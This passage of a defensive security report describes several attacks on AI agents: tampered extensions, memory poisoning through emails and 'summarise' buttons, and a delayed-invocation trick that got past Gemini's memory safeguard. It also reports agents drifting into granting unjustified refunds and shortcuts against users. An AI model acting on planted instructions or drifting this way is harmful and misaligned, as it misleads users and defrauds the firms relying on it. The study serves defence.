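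An attacker can also replace the agent's own software. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension under Anthropic's verified account. It affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor figures that anoni.net cites. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, sent out details about the computer and tried to give the attacker a way to log in. An Anthropic employee said the company had not built or published that version and that nobody had broken into its systems.

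As in the Forever Security case, removing the original file was not enough, because updating the extension left the malicious version's settings on the computer. Cursor also updates extensions automatically by default, so even careful users could have received the tampered version without choosing to install anything.

### Matching the defence to the route

The strongest defence for settings is a rule that the project cannot override. Claude Code gives company-managed settings priority over all others, so Priya's employer could use them to stop projects from approving their own servers and to allow only servers on its own list. According to Adversa AI, this would block the whole TrustFall attack on any machine with the rule, regardless of the project's contents or the model used.

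Instruction files need other measures because a useful agent has to follow some of these files. The NVIDIA team suggests pinning software libraries to exact versions, monitoring instruction files for unexpected edits and protecting them with security software. Monitoring would help with a library that rewrites an existing AGENTS.md. It would help less with Priya's Downloads folder, where new files arrive all day with no approved version to compare them to.

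Claude Code's default "auto" mode has a second model review the agent's actions in place of the user and block the ones it judges unsafe. This might catch an agent that is about to install a malicious package. But the second model can make mistakes, and it reviews only the agent's actions, so it would miss a server that the host starts by itself.

Skills need both kinds of defence, since a skill's text influences the model and its code runs on the computer. A reviewer or scanner that checks only one of these could miss something harmful in the other. A publisher's signature could show that the skill has not changed since release, but not that it is safe.

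The Forever Security attack depended on the agent being able to edit its own settings. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the folder where the user started it, but a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. A sandbox prevents this for the commands it covers by having the operating system limit what they can reach. Programmers sometimes want their agent to change its own configuration, and with this restriction they would have to make or confirm each change themselves, which would take most people a few minutes a month.

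## False or planted entries in an agent's memory

Instruction files, settings and skills change when a person or a program edits them, but an agent writes to its own memory as it works. A stranger with no access to the property firm's computers can therefore try to add a memory entry just by emailing the firm.

### From an email to an action

Suppose a fraudster tells the firm by email that the accounts team has a new address for invoices. The email does harm only if it gets through the whole memory cycle:

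1. The assistant reads the email while sorting Helen's inbox.
2. It writes a note to the memory store that invoices go to the new address.
3. The store keeps the note. The host may later merge it with others into a summary, which may not mention that the address came from an email.
4. Weeks later, Helen asks the assistant to file an invoice, and the host retrieves the note because it is about invoices.
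5. The assistant acts on the note and sends the invoice to the fraudster.

An ordinary prompt injection works only while its text is in the model's input. A planted memory entry can take effect when Helen mentions an invoice, even if she deleted the email long before and her request contains nothing suspicious.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study from June 2026, identify four channels through which agents write to memory:

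| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | At the property firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit write | An instruction to remember something | The instruction | Helen asks the assistant to remember that she is away on Fridays |
| Write prompted by the system prompt | Content that seems to fit a standing rule, such as one to save useful information | The model's judgement | The assistant notes Marlow Heating's new phone number |
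| Compaction | The conversation gets too long, or the session ends | The model's summary | The host condenses a morning of email into a few lines |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The agent finishes a task in a new way or recovers from an error | The model's judgement | The assistant saves the steps it took to chase late rent |

A filter can look for the command that an explicit write to memory requires, but text can reach memory through the other channels without such a command. Procedures are the most consequential entries because they specify what the agent should do, not just what is true. Some agents refine a procedure each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as proven, so a planted step can become more firmly established with use.

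### Why a 99 percent write rate says little

The risk from a planted entry on one later task is a product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved).

The following rates are invented. Assistant A writes 99 percent of planted notes to memory, retrieves a stored note in 20 percent of relevant tasks and acts on 30 percent of those it retrieves. Its risk of acting on a planted note in a relevant task is 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 6 percent. Assistant B writes 40 percent to memory, retrieves 90 percent and acts on 80 percent, for a risk of about 29 percent. B's risk is nearly five times as high as A's, but a test based only on what was stored in memory would rank B as much safer.

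A stored note gets another chance with every relevant task. Write r for the chance of retrieval and a for the chance that the assistant acts on what it retrieves. If tasks are independent, the risk over n of them is

P(harm within n tasks) = P(written) × (1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ).

For assistant A, the risk grows from 6 percent on one task to about 70 percent over 20 tasks. The 70 percent is probably too high because real tasks are not independent, as with repeated sessions in a folder with a planted file. But a low rate per task is still not very reassuring if the note stays in memory for a year.

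Rates multiplied in this way must come from the same agent and the same attack. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against assuming that a success probability measured in one experiment will hold in another.

### How much access attackers needed

Early attacks required more access than later ones. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could edit the agent's memory or knowledge base directly, much as CodeWall's agent could have edited Lilli's prompts. *MINJA* (2025) required only conversations with the agent, but this kind of attack threatens other people only if they share the agent's memory with the attacker.

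*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to a single interaction, though the attacker also needed access to the model's weights. The memory system later retrieved the planted entry in at most 35.4 percent of related queries. When it did, the model produced the attacker's chosen output in up to 76.6 percent of cases. Even if both maximums came from the same setting, the attack would have worked on only about 27 percent of related queries.

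Two other studies from 2026 assume an attacker with much less access, who puts text in a document, web page or email and waits for an agent to read it.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks across seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each test, they gave the agent a normal task with planted text in the material, and another language model judged whether the text's message had reached the agent's memory store. If it had, they made a related request in a new session, and the judging model assessed whether the entry affected the agent's behaviour. The researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.

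Both agents tested, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences between them come from the agents' software and prompts. In the table, "later effect" is the share of successfully written entries that influenced the new session.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: written | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
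| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Text aimed at compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact presented as ordinary knowledge | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

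Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Hermes stored about twice as many planted entries as OpenClaw, but attacks on it were roughly eight times as likely to succeed overall.

Most of that gap comes from retrieval. Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is always in the model's input. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes also has a looser rule about what to save and condenses its memory sooner. These choices presumably make Hermes better at long tasks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful also make it easier to poison.

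The study used only one model. In the email, Slack and web tests, the planted text arrived in a block labelled as external data, which the agent had instructions to distrust. An agent in real use may not get that warning.

### Writes and later effects in a second study

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code in September 2026. The researchers hid an instruction in 360 documents, each containing an ordinary quiz question, and asked the agent to answer the question. In a new session, they gave the agent a routine job in a simulated office, such as creating a calendar event, and checked whether it leaked private information to the attacker.

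OpenClaw stored the instruction in 99.4 percent of tests when the document was plain text, and in 73.7 percent across text, PDFs and images. The later attack succeeded in 55.5 percent of tests on average, ranging from 37.8 percent for email to 87.8 percent for calendar events. The 99.4 percent figure alone would therefore greatly overstate the risk to an email assistant.

Claude Code stored less, 66.9 percent, but its later attack rate was 81.7 percent. If the later sessions all began with the entry already in memory, as the design suggests, the combined rates are about 41 percent for OpenClaw and 55 percent for Claude Code. The agent that stored fewer planted instructions was then the more dangerous one. (Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results do not show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.)

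The researchers also checked whether planted entries lose their effect after harmless sessions, and found no consistent decline. After five such sessions, the success rate of the calendar attack on Claude Code fell from 96.7 to 93.3 percent, while that of the email attack on OpenClaw fell from 36.7 to 10.0 percent. The percentages look like counts out of 30, so the small drop for the calendar attack could easily be chance, but the drop for the email attack is probably real.

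### Filters that look for instructions

Many agents already have filters against prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on planted memories. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to judge the text. Overall, it caught 67.7 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4 percent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to save something, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like legitimate content.

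Retraining or adapting the filters to memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38.3 to 47.7 percent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. PromptArmor got slightly worse.

A planted memory entry can be a false statement that contains no instructions. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the effect of such entries on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an agent must find answers in a long history of conversations. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer as fact. These 360 entries made up 1.2 percent of the stored memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent.

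Aegis screens everything before storing it. In a separate test, the screen caught 83.2 percent of indirect prompt injections, but it stopped none of the 360 false entries. Karunanidhi argues that no filter that reads only the new text can do much better, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. The filter would need information from another source to tell them apart.

The attack was less diluted than the figure of 1.2 percent suggests. The attacker knew the questions in advance and reused their wording in the false entries, and a false entry came first in the search results for every question. An attacker who had to guess what Helen would ask next month would do worse, though it is easy to guess that a property firm will eventually need an address for invoices.

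### Planted memories in real products

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how the instruction made the macOS app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server in all later conversations. Rehberger had reported in May 2024 that outsiders could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

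Rehberger demonstrated the data theft in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix reduced the harm a planted entry could do by closing the route through which the data left the app, but web pages and documents could still plant entries in memory as easily as before.

Google had a stricter rule for Gemini, which generally does not use its memory tool while processing untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around the rule with a document that delayed the memory write until the user's next reply, so Gemini treated it as the user's request. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates the report to February 2025. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini shows a notice with a link whenever it saves something, so an attentive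 user could have caught the false entry.

Both of these were demonstrations by a researcher, but Microsoft (2026) found companies trying something similar on the public. Over 60 days, it examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that aimed to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing the request for a summary and an instruction meant to make the assistant favour the company in future. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools for making such buttons were available online.

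Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The practice is common enough to worry about, but nobody has published how many people's assistants now hold such an entry.

These buttons also defeat a simple check on where text came from, because the request arrives as the user's own message. An instruction hierarchy therefore gives it the user's authority, even though the user never read it.

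### Change without an attacker

An agent's memory can also make it less safe when nobody is attacking. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They had a coding agent work through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it learned, without changing the model's weights. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With its saved strategies in the input, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

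The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This single simulation, with ten test questions at each check, shows that one event can change an agent's conduct but not how often this happens.

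Shao and colleagues also gave seven models memories of past experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the memories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test measures how far models follow a misleading record, not how often agents create one.

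Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still well short of the original 99.4 percent. The rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

This kind of drift is hard to catch by reviewing entries one at a time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each update may look reasonable while memories that are more useful for finishing tasks slowly replace memories about safety. At the property firm, "Helen prefers short emails" and "Helen was annoyed when I asked about an obvious reply" might both be accurate, but after 50 such notes the assistant may stop asking before it sends an email.

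Some developers also let agents propose changes to their own prompts. *Safe Personal RSI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a 2026 paper from the team behind the health assistant Kicker, tested a procedure for checking such changes. It runs the old and new instructions on the same cases, tries to repair any failures, and keeps the old version if nothing passes. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky edits. With Qwen3-14B, adopting those edits without the check would have raised the number of attack runs with a violation from 21 of 140 to 39 for one edit and 55 for the other.

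Eight of the 20 rejections were for insufficient usefulness and 12 for risk. This part of the study used only risky edits, so it does not show how many good edits the procedure would reject.

### Why memory cannot simply be frozen

A firm can approve a system prompt once and block later changes, but an assistant's memory has to keep changing. If the firm froze the memory too, the assistant would still recommend Marlow Heating after the firm had hired someone else, and Helen would have to explain her preferences again in every session. A digest of the whole store would also change with every legitimate note, so comparing digests would not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

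A less drastic rule would be to save only what users say themselves. Karunanidhi tested roughly this by marking the entries that contained the right answers as untrusted, with no attack under way. When the system gave strong preference to trusted entries, it retrieved none of the answers, and accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent. The email assistant would have a similar problem, because most of what it needs to know about tenants and suppliers arrives by email.

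The agent did at least admit its ignorance in 96 percent of its answers. That may be acceptable for some uses, since an assistant that does not know the address for invoices is better than one that has the wrong address. But a firm could get the same result more easily by switching memory off.

### Source labels

The most popular proposal for keeping memory both useful and safe is to record where each entry came from. How well this works depends on how the system uses that record.

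Aegis uses the label to rank search results. Each entry gets a score,

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms,

where similarity measures how well the entry matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, a trusted entry stays ahead as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 × w_t / w_s.

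With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The false entries had an average advantage of about 0.32, so the ranking barely helped. Accuracy was 31.7 percent with it and 30.0 percent without it. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5 percent. But the same weights hid every correct answer in the test described above.

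Karunanidhi suggests limiting untrusted entries to a fixed share of the search results instead. This would keep some room for genuine emails, though a false entry could still take one of the places. Nobody has tested the limit on this system. The *MemPoison* (2026) benchmark offers some independent evidence that ranking by source is a weak defence. Planted entries changed between 55 and 67 percent of answers without a defence, and still changed 52 percent when the system took the reliability of sources into account.

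Source labels can give more protection when they control actions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can turn a suggestion from a web page into a note about the user's habits when it summarises what it has read, in the third step of the memory cycle. In one set of tests, this happened to at least 95.8 percent of the planted content. The system in the paper therefore keeps the source label outside the text, where the model cannot rewrite it, and gives each claim no more authority than its least trusted source.

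Before each tool call, the system checks which memories support it. Memories from outside sources may support reading, but sending, buying or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation from the user. In the example, the assistant could mention the new address for invoices but could not send anything there until Helen approved it.

With this check, the system blocks any high-risk action that lacks a recorded confirmation. None of the unauthorised high-risk actions in the tests went through, while 93.3 percent did in one set of tests without the check. Every attack in the tests lacked a confirmation, so the result follows almost directly from the rule. The check also depends on correct labels and covers only actions, so a false fact that merely leads to a wrong answer would pass.

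Labels can be wrong. Karunanidhi summarises a proof by Louck that an attacker can pass untrusted content off as trusted unless the system permanently records each entry's origin when it is first written. The attacker can do this through the agent's own summaries, for example, or through a trusted tool that repeats the content. Even recording the origin may not be enough in cases like Microsoft's summary buttons, where the host would correctly record that the request came from the user's account.

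*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives trust scores to the agents that write to a shared memory and blocks any agent whose score falls below 0.3. In a simulation with synthetic agents, one agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to plant false entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations. If the score fell in the usual way for this kind of formula, about three-quarters of the false entries would have been stored before the block. The method would do little to protect the email assistant, which is not malicious but sometimes accepts false information from an email.

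### Approval before writing

Rehberger recommends that assistants ask the user before saving anything. Huang, Zhang and Jia tested a simple version of this, a reminder in the prompt not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. On OpenClaw, the reminder reduced the write rate for PDFs and images from about half to zero. For plain text, the rate fell only from 100 to 66.7 percent on OpenClaw and from 96.7 to 84.4 percent on Claude Code.

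The reminder also told the agent to ask before acting on a stored rule that might disclose information. This instruction had almost no effect. Once the entry was in memory, the attack still succeeded in 96.7 percent of tests on both agents. The model may have taken the stored rule as evidence that the user had already agreed.

A reminder is only text, and the model may not follow it. A host that held every write until the user clicked "save" would not depend on the model's compliance, but these tests did not include one. Helen would still have to notice that the address was wrong, and she might not look closely after approving forty harmless notes about tenants' phone numbers.

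Automatic checks may catch more than filters for injection do. In *MemPoison*, checking each new entry for consistency before storing it reduced the share of corrupted answers to 20.1 percent, and having a language model judge each write reduced it to 17.8 percent. Accuracy without an attack stayed near 94 percent. These results may be compatible with Karunanidhi's zero out of 360, because a consistency check can compare the new text with information the agent already has. A fraudster's address for invoices will stand out if the memory already holds the real one, but the check has nothing to compare it with if it is the first address the assistant receives.

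### Expiry and rollback

In the tests with harmless sessions, planted entries did not reliably fade by themselves, so the host has to delete them. In the invented example, making the entry expire after five relevant tasks instead of 20 reduces assistant A's risk from about 70 to 26 percent. No study discussed here measures the effect of expiry on its own. Expiry would also delete Helen's signature and the boiler company's name unless someone renewed them, and an attacker could plant the entry again by sending another email.

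Rollback restores an earlier state after someone discovers a problem. Karunanidhi recorded the identifier of every false entry when it was written, and so could restore the original memory by removing exactly those entries. A firm under attack has no such list, but if every entry carried its source and the time of writing, the firm could do nearly the same by deleting everything that came from the fraudster's email.

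A deleted entry may come back. In Kicker's tests, the team deleted a travel itinerary from memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes of inactivity, an entry with the itinerary was back, because the original content and conversation history remained and the system had extracted it again. Kicker's software has a more thorough way to forget a person, which also clears summaries and cancels pending background work, but the test did not cover it.

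Restoring the prompt while keeping the memory can fail too. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it collect memories under the new description. A judge model scored its decisiveness on five tasks, such as whether to approve a contract. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place, it fell only to 5.4, so

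(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

or about two-thirds of the change, remained. The experiment is very small and used one family of models, so the exact figure means little. But it is what one would expect, since the old prompt and the new memories reach the model in the same input. To undo a bad week, the firm would have to restore the prompt, remove the notes that the assistant wrote under it, and clear the emails and summaries from which it could write them again.

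## Signing and pinning an agent's specification

The property firm needs a reliable way to recognise the text it approved, so that it can restore last month's system prompt or notice that a tool definition has changed since March. A person can compare two copies of a four-sentence prompt by eye, but software is needed when a host fetches hundreds of tool definitions again every few hours. Engineers have long used two techniques for this. Pinning records a digest of the approved text and flags any text that doesn't match, while a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the text. The harder decisions are which fields to hash, whose keys to trust and what to do when a check fails.

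### From a tool definition to a digest

Suppose the mail supplier's server sends this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "title": "Send email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
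}
```

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single letter gives a completely different digest, and there is no practical way to write another text with the same digest.

The hash function works on bytes, but JSON can represent the same data with different bytes. Programs may put `name` and `description` in a different order, add spaces or format numbers differently. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), one of the proposals described below, gives the example of Node.js writing `{"a":1}` and Python writing `{"a": 1.0}` for the same value. The two have different digests even though nobody has edited the data.

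The solution is a canonical form, one agreed byte layout for the same data. Most of the proposals use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published internet specification. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and allows only one way to write each number. The definition above becomes a single line, broken here to fit the page:

```
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":false},
"description":"Send an email from the user's account.",
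"inputSchema":{"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},
"to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["to","body"],
"type":"object"},"name":"send_mail","title":"Send email"}
```

Write T for the definition, C for the conversion to canonical form and H for the hash function. When the manager approves the tool in March, the host stores

D1 = H(C(T)).

In June the host computes D2 the same way from whatever the server sends. If D2 equals D1, the model will receive what the manager approved.

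Some harmless differences still cause an alarm. The scheme sorts fields but not lists, because order can matter in a list. If the supplier's software starts listing the required fields as `body, to`, D2 differs from D1 even though the meaning is the same.

### What a signature adds

A digest does not show who wrote the text. For that, the supplier creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to its customers. Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft for signing MCP tools, sets out the procedure:

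1. The supplier converts the definition to canonical form and adds a label that says what kind of document it is.
2. It signs the result with its private key and attaches the signature, with an identifier for the key, to the definition.
3. The host removes the signature from the definition it received, rebuilds the canonical form and the label, and checks the signature with the public key.
4. The host looks for the key in its own list of trusted keys.

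The check can fail in three ways, which Assay reports separately. The signature may be missing, it may not match the text, or it may be valid but come from a key the host does not trust. If the host did not check whether it trusts the key, a valid signature would prove very little, because anyone can create a key pair and sign a harmful definition with it.

The label stops an attacker from passing off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. Its length is part of the signed data, so the supplier and the host must use the same number. The draft gives the length as 35 bytes in one place and 38 in another; 35 is correct. If a supplier's software used 38, every correct host would reject its signatures.

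Signatures and pins detect different things. If the supplier rewrites the description and signs it, the signature is valid, but the digest changes to D2 and the pin check raises an alarm. An old signature also stays valid, so if the supplier withdraws a faulty version of `send_mail`, an attacker could send the firm that version again with its genuine signature. Assay's draft does not protect against this, but a host that had pinned the corrected version would notice the switch.

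### Three pins on `send_mail`

The host could pin only the tool's name, the name and description that the manager read, or the whole object. The table shows which later edits each pin would detect, assuming the host uses canonical form.

| Edit after approval | Name | Name and description | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's software writes the fields in another order | No | No | No |
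| The supplier rewrites the description | No | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier adds an optional `bcc` field to the input schema | No | No | Yes |
| The supplier changes `readOnlyHint` to true | No | No | Yes |
| The supplier changes the title | No | No | Yes |
| The supplier adds a second tool and leaves `send_mail` alone | No | No | No |
| The server starts to keep a copy of each email | No | No | No |

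The whole-object digest changes from D1 to D2 in the second to fifth rows. The change in the fourth row, which labels `send_mail` as read-only, is easy to overlook. A host may use this annotation to decide whether to ask for confirmation, so the change could stop the host from asking Helen before it sends an email. The manager's approval window may never have shown the field.

All three pins cover only `send_mail`, so none applies to the second tool, even though the model receives that tool's definition in every request. The host therefore also has to block any unpinned tool or pin the whole manifest.

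The developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project from 2026, measured the difference between such pins on eight hostile changes and three harmless ones. The ranges come from different ways of tidying the data before hashing:

| What the pin covers | Hostile changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 1 or 2 of 8 | 0 to 2 of 3 |
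| All fields that MCP defines | 5 or 6 of 8 | 0 to 3 of 3 |
| The whole object as it arrived | 6 or 7 of 8 | 0 to 3 of 3 |

Sorting the fields and resolving references within the schema removed two of the whole-object pin's three false alarms without causing it to miss any more attacks. Tidying the wording as well removed the last false alarm but also hid one hostile change. The test used eight changes chosen by one developer, so the percentages mean little. The ordering is expected, though, because a pin cannot detect a change in a field it leaves out.

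No pin detected the eighth change, because the definition referred to a schema at another web address and only the schema changed. A host can refuse to pin such definitions, or it can fetch the schema and pin that too. MCP definitions also include icons by address, so an icon can change undetected in the same way, though a changed icon can mislead only the person who looks at it.

These gaps may affect the model less than the user. jkelly-dev1 tested five of the changes that a pin on name and description can miss, using 120 calls, including controls, to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the changes had no measurable effect on what the models did. But in one case Claude refused the task in all six trials and GPT-5.6 Terra called the altered tool in all six, whereas the result of checking a pin does not depend on which model the firm uses.

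### From one tool to the whole specification

The same method works for the other texts. The host can hash the system prompt, OFFICE.md and the settings file byte for byte, and then hash the list of digests to get one value for the whole set:

D = H(D_prompt, D_tools, D_files, D_settings).

If D matches, every part matches; otherwise, the individual digests show which part changed. The host has to hash the final assembled prompt, or it could miss a change like the July 2025 one to Grok's prompt. D excludes memory because memory changes with every note.

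This arrangement already exists for model files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format in which one signature covers a list of file digests. The list can include digests of the model's weights, configuration files and datasets (OpenSSF, 2025). A valid signature would therefore cover W and the files shipped with it, but not the four sentences that the property firm later gave the model.

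### Where the proposals stand

MCP itself has no signatures on tools. The sample tool list in the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives each tool a name, title, description, input schema and icons, but has no field for a digest or a signature. Several groups have proposed ways to address this.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which a tool's provider signs a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new signed version and fresh approval from the user. The design can also use OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to another. An identity provider, such as a company's existing login service, then issues a token tied to one version of one tool.

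The proposal has working code in *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, a package that developers can add to existing servers. All of its security features are optional. The package's files on PyPI, the Python package registry, have no provenance record, so users cannot verify where the package came from in the way it lets them verify where tools come from. In *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits said that ETDI could be a robust solution if widely adopted, but that it needs a system for managing keys, which MCP servers do not have to provide.

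**SEP-1766**, a proposal to the MCP project, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. The digest identifies one exact definition, so a company can approve it once for all its staff. Publishing a digest gives no protection by itself, because a server that changes the definition can publish a new digest or dishonestly keep publishing the old one. The host has to compute the digest itself and compare it with a stored one.

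MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design decision by a team that builds software for controlling MCP servers, described SEP-1766 as open and unmerged on 1 May 2026. The team decided to build it anyway and had finished the digest calculation and a standalone checker. MCP proposals move from draft through review to accepted and final, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The project's index from late November 2026 does not list SEP-1766 as accepted or final. This does not mean the project rejected it, because under the project's rules a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days, and a new sponsor can revive it.

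**MCPS**, Sharif's proposal, adds signed identities ("passports"), signed messages and signed tool definitions to MCP. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as Sharif's individual submission, with no IETF stream. A second version followed in August.

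The draft tells suppliers to sign only a tool's name, description, input schema and author's web address, although it says that its tool signatures cover the full tool object. A supplier could therefore change `readOnlyHint` without changing the digest. MCPS also signs each message, which would expose tampering on the way to the firm but not a change made by the supplier, because the supplier's signature on the altered message would be valid. The August version still sets up its security in the handshake that opened an MCP session, so it will probably need revision now that MCP works without sessions.

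A gateway is a program that checks what passes between agents and tool servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), marked as a draft, gives each tool a fingerprint of two digests, one for the description and one for the input schema. If either changes, the gateway reports a critical threat. As in MCPS, the fingerprint leaves out the title and the annotations.

The specification also requires the gateway to update the version of the stored fingerprint after a change. A developer might take this to mean replacing the old digests with the new ones. The gateway would then issue one alert and accept the altered tool on the next check, unless someone intervened before then.

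**Signed Agent Cards.** A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and gives the address where other agents should send work. A false card can redirect that work, and it can also carry a prompt injection, because the card's text can end up in another agent's input. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that version 1.0 specified exactly how to sign a card, using the same canonical form as the proposals above. The official Python and JavaScript toolkits include the signing code, and *car-a2a 0.6.0* is a separate implementation in Rust.

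Signing remains optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that, under the A2A specification, cards may be signed and clients should verify any signatures they find. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that in the AG2 agent framework, the server's owner has to turn on signing and the client's owner has to turn on verification. If an attacker removes a card's signature, a client that accepts unsigned cards will therefore still accept the card.

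**Sigstore** is an open-source project that lets people sign software without keeping a long-term private key. A signer proves who they are through an ordinary login, and whoever checks the signature states which identity and login provider they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows for AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing software in April 2025. The software also accepts ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. NVIDIA signs models in the software's format just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. A skill, like a model, is a folder of files, so the method should work for skills, but there seems to be no established Sigstore scheme for them yet.

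| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Research proposal, not part of MCP | Optional Python package |
| SEP-1766 | Proposal, neither accepted nor final | Partly built in MCP Hangar |
| MCPS | Individual internet draft | The main text of the draft names none |
| Microsoft's gateway | Draft specification | The draft sets rules for versions in Microsoft's own toolkit |
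| A2A card signing | Part of the A2A 1.0 standard, but optional | Python, JavaScript and Rust |
| OpenSSF model signing | Published specification, in use for models | Yes |

So there are adopted ways to sign a model and an agent's public description, but not the tool definitions that MCP servers send. A firm can still pin those definitions today without waiting for a standard, because its own host can compute D1. In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a beta program that does this for any MCP server and any host. It runs between the server and the host, and withholds each new or changed tool from the model until the user approves it.

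### Who signs what

Different parts of the specification need different signers. The mail supplier should sign `send_mail`, the developer should sign the base prompt, and the property firm should sign OFFICE.md. The host needs a rule for which key may sign which part. Without one, it would accept a new system prompt signed with the mail supplier's key.

The firm could also sign its own list of approved digests. The supplier's signature shows that the supplier published a definition, and the firm's shows that somebody at the firm accepted it. An attacker who stole the supplier's key could then sign a new definition but could not add its digest to the firm's list.

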